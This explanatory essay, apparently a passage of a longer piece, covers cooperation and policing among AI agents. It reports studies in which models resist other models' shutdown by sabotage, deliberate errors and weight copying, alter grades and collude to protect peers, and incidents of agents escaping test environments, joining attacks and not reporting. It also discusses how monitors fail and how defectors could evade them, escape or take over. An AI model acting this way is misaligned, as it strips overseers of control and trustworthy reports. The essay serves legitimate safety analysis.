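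The team first tested simple programs that follow fixed rules. When they switched off punishment after 15 rounds, cooperation quickly declined and the lake emptied, so punishment had supported cooperation among those programs. The team didn't repeat the test with language models, so we don't know how much punishment mattered in that case.

Some of the language-model villages ran without voting, information about neighbours, or both. Villages with neither lasted about 16 rounds on average, out of a maximum of 50. Those with information about neighbours but no vote lasted about 18. Voting alone worked much better in some cases, such as villages that started with selfish instructions, which lasted 38 rounds. A shared rule may help because everyone then knows how much fishing is too much. Without one, agents can copy whoever has caught the most fish recently.

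The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did best where fish reproduced quickly, often surviving close to the 50-round limit. Reasoning models therefore don't always cooperate less.

### Contracts, mediators and reputations

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. They tested six set-ups: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own points in four games:

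- In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can give up one point to give the other two.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5, and a player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns.
- The public goods game has three players, who either contribute or don't.

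When the agents played once with no further rules, the newer models nearly always made the selfish choice, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in the other games but free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game. The same model never free-rode in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, where it played 15 rounds instead of one and was not told to maximise its own points. A model's behaviour in one version of the game is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

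The team then added four kinds of mechanism. With repetition, the same agents kept meeting, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. With reputation, agents changed partners but could see a new partner's recent moves, and a fuller version also showed the moves of that partner's earlier partners. With mediation, agents could let a third party choose their moves using a plan that everyone could read in advance. With contracts, agents agreed on payments that depended on what each did. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

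In the scores below, 0 means everyone acted selfishly and 1 means everyone cooperated. The last column shows what happened when the researchers simulated a population in which models that earned more points became more common.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not tested |
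| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that, as long as repeated interactions are likely enough to continue, cooperation can be stable among rational players under each of four mechanisms: repetition, the fuller version of reputation, mediation, and contracts. The differences in score therefore reflect how well the models used each mechanism.

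Contracts did best and are the closest of the four to punishment. In the three-player game, free riding gains a player half a point, whatever the others do. A contract that takes more than half a point from each free rider and gives it to the others therefore makes contributing the better choice. The game makes this transfer automatically, so no agent has to give up points to enforce the contract, and second-order free riding disappears. CoopEval did not test punishment that requires the punishing agents to give up their own points.

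Reputation did worst. When an agent had just acted selfishly, its next partner acted selfishly toward it 80% to 100% of the time, so free riders did lose out. But agents also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. In addition, an agent that refuses to help a free rider looks like a free rider to its next partner. The fuller record contains enough information to tell the two apart, but the models did even worse with it.

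The impressive scores after selection come from populations in which weaker models had become less common. GPT-4o, for example, scored only 0.24 under mediation and often failed to delegate to the mediator. Real groups of agents may not be able to replace unreliable members so easily.

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, an article about the project, Tewolde cautions that the ranking applies to these versions of the mechanisms, and that tests against deceptive opponents are still under way. He also describes a follow-up experiment in which agents were given a score for their similarity to their partner. They generally cooperated more when the score was higher, even when the scores were random. As with the slime mould's recognition proteins, a cheater that displayed such a cue would also receive cooperation.

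### Designing institutions for agents

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 position paper, argues that AI models can harm their group, for example by overusing a shared resource, even when each model is well aligned, meaning that it acts as its developers intend. The paper therefore argues that researchers should evaluate a society of agents together with its rules. It recommends testing the same models with different group members, ways of enforcing rules and ways of repairing cooperation after it breaks down.

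The paper focuses on sanctions but says that its central claim is not that agents need more punishment. Among the dangers it lists are punishment cascades, in which one penalty leads to others. In the public goods game, every token spent on punishment destroys four in total, one from the punisher and three from the target. If a cascade led four agents to each spend three tokens punishing one another, they would wipe out everything they could have gained from full cooperation.

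The low rate of retaliation in the 32-billion-parameter model and its smaller relatives suggests that cascades driven by revenge may be uncommon, at least in simple games. Mistakes about who deserves punishment could still start one, for example if an agent treats another's refusal to help a free rider as a new offence. The position paper therefore calls for sanctions that are understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible.

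When agents design rules themselves, they seem to prefer central enforcement. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed what rules their group should have in 30 runs. They proposed many penalties, but only ones that an overseer or the simulation itself would apply. They never proposed a rule under which an agent would give up its own resources to punish another, though a separate process that evolved rules automatically did produce one. Central enforcement avoids second-order free riding, but everyone depends on the overseer to notice violations and act fairly.

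Punishment may also fail to deter an agent that keeps no memory between tasks. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for shared databases that agents maintain, concludes that sanctions for such agents can't rely on deterrence alone and need technical enforcement. Suspending an agent's privileges limits the damage it can do even if it learns nothing. The suspension polices the agent without punishing it, much as a honeybee worker polices another worker by eating its egg.

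Two other proposals extend the idea beyond sanctions. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes aligning the whole system of interacting agents, including their roles and incentives. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) sets out seven design principles and calls for experiments that compare institutions systematically. It also says people should keep authority over a system's goals and over which risks are acceptable. Both proposals are mostly plans for research, and experiments so far give little guidance on which institutions would work outside simple games.

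### Do models report each other?

The public goods games test whether agents will give up some of their own payoff to enforce cooperation when the rules reveal what each agent contributed and guarantee that punishments take effect. They don't test whether agents could detect and stop a capable system that hides what it is doing. Stopping such a system would depend a lot on whether agents that notice misconduct report it.

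*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that models may protect each other instead of punishing free riders. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5. Researchers told each model about its past interactions with another model but never asked it to protect that model. All eight took steps to prevent the other model's shutdown in at least some cases. They introduced deliberate errors into their work, disabled shutdown processes and tried to copy the other model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. The highest rate of this behaviour was 99%. Models protected cooperative partners more, but also protected partners they recognised as uncooperative.

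Some of the models evaluated others and, according to Fortune (2026), sometimes altered the scores to protect the model they were grading. The researchers told Fortune that models may be copying human loyalty or may be generally averse to harming other agents, either of which would make them unreliable police. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also played in CoopEval, where they nearly always took the selfish option in one-off games. A model that readily takes points from another in a game may therefore still protect it from shutdown.

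Agents also failed to report misconduct in a real incident. In 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test began to coordinate, and many joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that investigators found only a handful of agents that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did. The outside investigators examined only part of the evidence, so they could have missed a report, but reporting was not the usual response.

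Agents may be more honest when asked directly. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of agents had learned to approve each other's work without seeing the complete record of how it was done. They did this in 50 of 60 cases, compared with 5 of 60 for agents with no history of collusion. When an auditor then asked whether the record had arrived, none of the colluding agents lied to cover for its partner. Direct questions could therefore reveal misconduct that agents wouldn't report on their own. But these agents only had to admit that a record was missing, which is much less serious than admitting that they had joined an attack.

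## Whether aligned AI systems could police a defector

A defector is an AI system that pursues aims contrary to those of its overseers and the systems around it. Some researchers expect aligned systems to stop any defector that appears. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is a prominent advocate of this view. Its critics include Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton.

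### Good AI against bad AI

LeCun made the argument in a 2019 exchange on Facebook, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and it has a button that disables that person, its best plan includes pressing the button. Nobody has to program the robot to protect itself, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

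LeCun replied that engineers would have to be very foolish to build such a machine without safeguards, and that they could correct its objective if it misbehaved. In case the safeguards failed, he proposed a second machine, "designed solely to neutralize an evil super-intelligent machine". He argued that with similar computing resources the second machine would win, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He compared such defenders to police with jurisdiction over AI systems but not people. The neuroscientist Tony Zador, who took LeCun's side, added that protector robots would be a deterrent, since a robot that attacked people would put itself at risk.

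LeCun gave a slightly different version to TIME in January 2024. If some AI behaves badly, he said, "you'll have smarter, good AIs taking them down", as police or armies do. He wanted AI research to stay open so that well-meaning developers would progress fast enough to stay ahead of bad actors. The interviewer objected that police have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if powerful AI were freely available. LeCun answered that many Americans already have access to very powerful weapons, though he also said those weapons endanger them much more than AI does.

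In the 2019 version the defender wins because it is specialised, and in the 2024 version because it is smarter. Specialisation helps most when both sides have to compete at the same task. A chess program can beat a more general AI at chess, but a defector could choose between breaking into computers, stealing money and manipulating people, so defenders would need to be good at stopping all of these. Being smarter helps more generally, but the defenders have that advantage only if the most capable system is on their side.

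### Must the defenders be aligned first?

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio agrees that a large and diverse set of safe AIs should help to counter a rogue AI if they are about as intelligent as it is. But developers must first know how to make the defenders safe, which he considers an unsolved problem. Russell had called the idea of protector robots terrifying in 2019, and Bengio took his point to be that the robots would carry weapons and could be misaligned too.

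Bengio worries most about a sudden jump in ability. Someone might find a better algorithm, run it on the enormous computing resources that already exist, and produce a system far ahead of all the others. The aligned majority would then be too weak to stop it. He also thinks attackers may have an advantage in computer security, because existing defences deal with attacks that a person has written one at a time, while an AI could launch many different attacks at once.

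Bengio points out in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that even if most developers are careful, one or a few malicious people could build a rogue AI once the method is widely available. LeCun also assumes that some bad AIs will exist, so the two disagree mainly about whether the defences would hold.

Bengio's *FAQ* includes a formula that separates this question from the others:

risk of catastrophe = P_A × [1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)] × (1 − P_D)

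P_A is the chance that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build an AI that outperforms people at a vast range of tasks. Given that such an AI is affordable, P_B is the chance that someone deliberately gives it a catastrophic goal, and P_C is the chance that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. P_D is the chance that existing defences then protect us.

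Suppose the first three inputs are each 0.5. The risk is then 0.375 × (1 − P_D), which is about 0.4% if the defences are 99% likely to hold and about 19% if they are 50% likely to. These values are only illustrative, but they show how much the risk depends on P_D. LeCun would also dispute the other inputs, since he thinks AI systems will be subservient to people. His argument about good AI is a reason to think P_D is high.

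### A coalition of AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that cooperating AIs band together, with human help, to stop any one AI from exploiting the rest or seizing too much control. He calls this coalition an AI Leviathan, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a state that people obey in exchange for protection.

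The idea comes from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that people often escape domination by the strongest individual because the others unite against him. Weapons help, since a small person with a pistol can defeat a large one. Hendrycks wants developers to build, early on, the technical means for AIs to cooperate in this way. He compares this with the internet, which its designers built without security in mind and engineers have been patching ever since.

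The coalition can work only if no single AI is stronger than all the others combined. Suppose one system controls 30% of the world's computing power and computing power decides the contest. The others could win if they all joined the coalition, but if systems with only 40% of the remaining power joined, the coalition would have 28% of the world's total and would lose. Second-order free riders could therefore cause the coalition to lose. Honeybees don't have this problem, because a worker that lays an egg is no stronger than the worker that eats it.

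Hendrycks notes that power often becomes very concentrated, as wealth has among people. If advanced AIs have few weaknesses to attack, there may also be no equivalent of the pistol.

A coalition that could stop any AI would be dangerous too. Hendrycks says collusion among its members against people would be catastrophic, so the coalition can't be fully independent of us. But he doubts people would have much to offer advanced AIs in return for protecting us, and he expects competition to favour AIs that don't rely on us. He still thinks a group of AIs with differing goals could plausibly be less risky than one powerful AI.

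Giving the coalition authority only over AI systems, as LeCun suggested for his police, wouldn't remove the danger, because someone would have to enforce that limit. The result could resemble the earlier model in which a powerful, selfish minority kept everyone else cooperating.

### Training a motive to police

Social insects police cheaters because doing so benefits them or their relatives. An AI system needs no such benefit, because developers can train it to report or block other systems and can pay for the computing power it uses. Developers also decide which systems to copy, so a system that leaves policing to others won't necessarily become more common.

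Companies could still free-ride, because a company that runs no monitors saves money and is partly protected by other companies' monitors. If its cheaper systems attract more customers, the share of systems that police others will fall.

Training may also fail to give AI systems the motive to police a defector. The models that sabotaged the shutdown of other models could act against another party, but they acted against their overseers.

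The argument that most AI systems would be aligned assumes that misalignment is rare and arises separately in each system, like a mutation in one bee. Suppose each system has a 1% chance of being misaligned. If the failures are independent, there would be about 99 aligned systems for every defector. But if they come from a flaw in a widely used training method, most systems could be misaligned in the same way, and there would be no aligned majority to police them. We can't tell from the average failure rate which situation we are in.

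Specialised defenders might reduce this problem. Bengio considers specialised AI systems much safer because they lack a broad understanding of people and society. Developers might therefore be able to trust a simple monitor sooner than a general-purpose AI, which supports LeCun's idea of specialised police. But a monitor with little understanding of people might miss a plan to manipulate them.

### Recognising a defector

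No known sign of an AI defector is as hard to fake as the smell of a fertile ant. A defector's actions may reveal it, but it could behave well until it had a good chance of success.

Hendrycks compares this with Volkswagen's cars, whose software reduced emissions only during official tests. He argues that if people shut down only the systems that look dangerous, those that hide their aims will survive and become more common. Policing that responds to visible misconduct could therefore make the remaining defectors harder to find.

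Defenders could instead inspect a system's internal workings, perhaps using other AI systems. Hendrycks recommends research on this but thinks advanced systems may be too complex for people to understand fully. Asking a system about its plans wouldn't always be enough, even if it answered honestly, because it might believe a dangerous plan was safe.

Detection is harder still if the police and the defector are copies of the same model. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a harmful action only 0.1% of the time. If they are copies that make identical mistakes, they will all miss it 10% of the time, and the second and third monitors will catch nothing that the first one misses. The copies might also share the defector's aims, in which case a monitor could recognise the harmful action and let it through.

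Clonal raider ants can police each other even though they are nearly identical genetically. A copy of an AI model might likewise recognise misconduct by another copy that had received different instructions. But this would help only if the monitoring copy could see the difference between them and had sound aims itself.

Using monitors from several developers should help, because they are less likely to have the same flaws. In a 2026 talk, which Belshaw transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), LeCun called for a wide diversity of AI assistants for cultural and political reasons. The project he described would train one large shared model that countries and companies could then adapt, so the resulting assistants might reflect different cultures but still share flaws.

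Defectors can also learn what the monitors miss. In the 2019 debate, LeCun suggested that a second AI could police a powerful one, much like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network. One program in the network produces fake examples, the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, and both improve through the contest. Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased, and that training the first program against a discriminator that never changes doesn't work well. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that an AI system with enough attempts could write harmful training data that passed a safety screen.

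The *Myxococcus* experiment can't show how policing would fare against a defector that adapts, because only the police could evolve in it.

### Speed, cost and escape

Software monitors can check an action before it takes effect, which is faster than any of the insects. But like the insects, they make mistakes. Suppose AI systems at a company take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day to catch at most ten harmful actions. A honeybee queen soon replaces most of the eggs that workers destroy by mistake, but a company that blocked 10,000 legitimate actions a day might make its monitor less strict, and the monitor would then miss more harmful actions.

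Defenders also have to fix the problems they detect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a critical review of Anthropic's public list of software flaws found by AI. The reviewers counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. Some of the others may be harmless, or maintainers may have fixed them without updating the list. But an attacker needs only one usable flaw that defenders have not yet fixed, or whose fix some users have not yet installed.

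A defector that can copy itself to other computers is even harder to stop. Bengio lists self-copying among the reasons people might be unable to unplug a dangerous AI. It might also gain power too quickly or without anyone noticing, and people who depend on it might resist switching it off. The parasitic Cape honeybee also spreads to new hosts, but it has to travel and then produce offspring, while software can copy itself wherever it finds suitable computers and a way in. Very large models need specialised hardware, which limits where they can run, so defenders have fewer places to watch.

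Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes two incidents from the summer of 2026. In one, an OpenAI agent that had escaped its test environment was involved in an attack on Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports LeCun's view that the agents in these incidents did what people had asked them to do, in badly designed test environments, and that such incidents are "totally preventable". He doesn't see them as a warning about rogue AI. If he is right about the agents' aims, they weren't defectors. But if an agent can escape while carrying out its instructions, one with worse aims might escape too. LeCun's explanation also relies on people confining agents better, not on good AI stopping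 bad AI.

*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet in six to 12 months. The incidents so far were much smaller, but if his forecast proved right, defenders would have no unaffected network left to use.

### When one success is too many

The most important difference between bees and AI may be how much harm one failure of policing does. About 1% of honeybee workers' eggs survive policing, and the colony can easily tolerate the few extra males. But a single success by a defecting AI system could be catastrophic.

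Suppose the defenders miss a fraction m of attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If the defenders miss only 0.1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With the honeybees' miss rate of 1%, it is more than 99.99%. To keep that chance to 1%, the defenders could miss no more than about one attempt in 100,000.

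During the 2019 debate, Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the alignment problem, while Russell was not. One reason for such caution is that a 0.1% risk may seem acceptable if we face it once, but not if we face it 1,000 times.

The attempts might not be independent, though. If 1,000 copies of a defector all try the same attack, the defenders may stop either all of them or none. In the extreme case, the chance of any success is 0.1%, but if one copy succeeds, all 1,000 do. But a defector that learns from its failures can make later attempts more likely to succeed. Good policing might also reduce the number of attempts by deterring some defectors, as Zador argued, but a system that expects its developers to replace it anyway has little to lose by trying.

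A good reply to this calculation is that one undetected action probably wouldn't be enough to cause a catastrophe. LeCun told TIME that it was preposterous to imagine someone switching on a gigantic computer that takes over the world a minute later. A defector might first have to get out of its test environment, obtain money and computing power, copy itself and gain control of important systems. The defenders could catch it at any of these stages.

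Suppose a plan has ten steps, and the defenders catch each one half the time. The chance that they miss all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so even mediocre monitors can be quite effective together. If they catch each step 90% of the time, the chance falls to one in ten billion. Even over 1,000 attempts, the chance that any succeeds is only one in ten million.

These figures assume that missing one step doesn't make the defenders more likely to miss the next. If the monitors have a blind spot, they may miss every step for the same reason. If one plan in 1,000 uses methods that they can't recognise, a plan has at least a 0.1% chance of succeeding, however many steps it has, and the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is again at least 63%.

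Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face found no agent that had alerted OpenAI, which shows that many opportunities for detection don't guarantee a warning. If each agent had decided independently, with even a 1% chance of reporting, a group of 500 would have produced at least one report more than 99% of the time. The lack of reports suggests that the agents shared some reason not to report, so adding more agents of the same kind might not have helped.

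Detection must also come early enough. If a defector copies itself to another company's computers at the third step, catching it at the eighth may stop only one of the copies.
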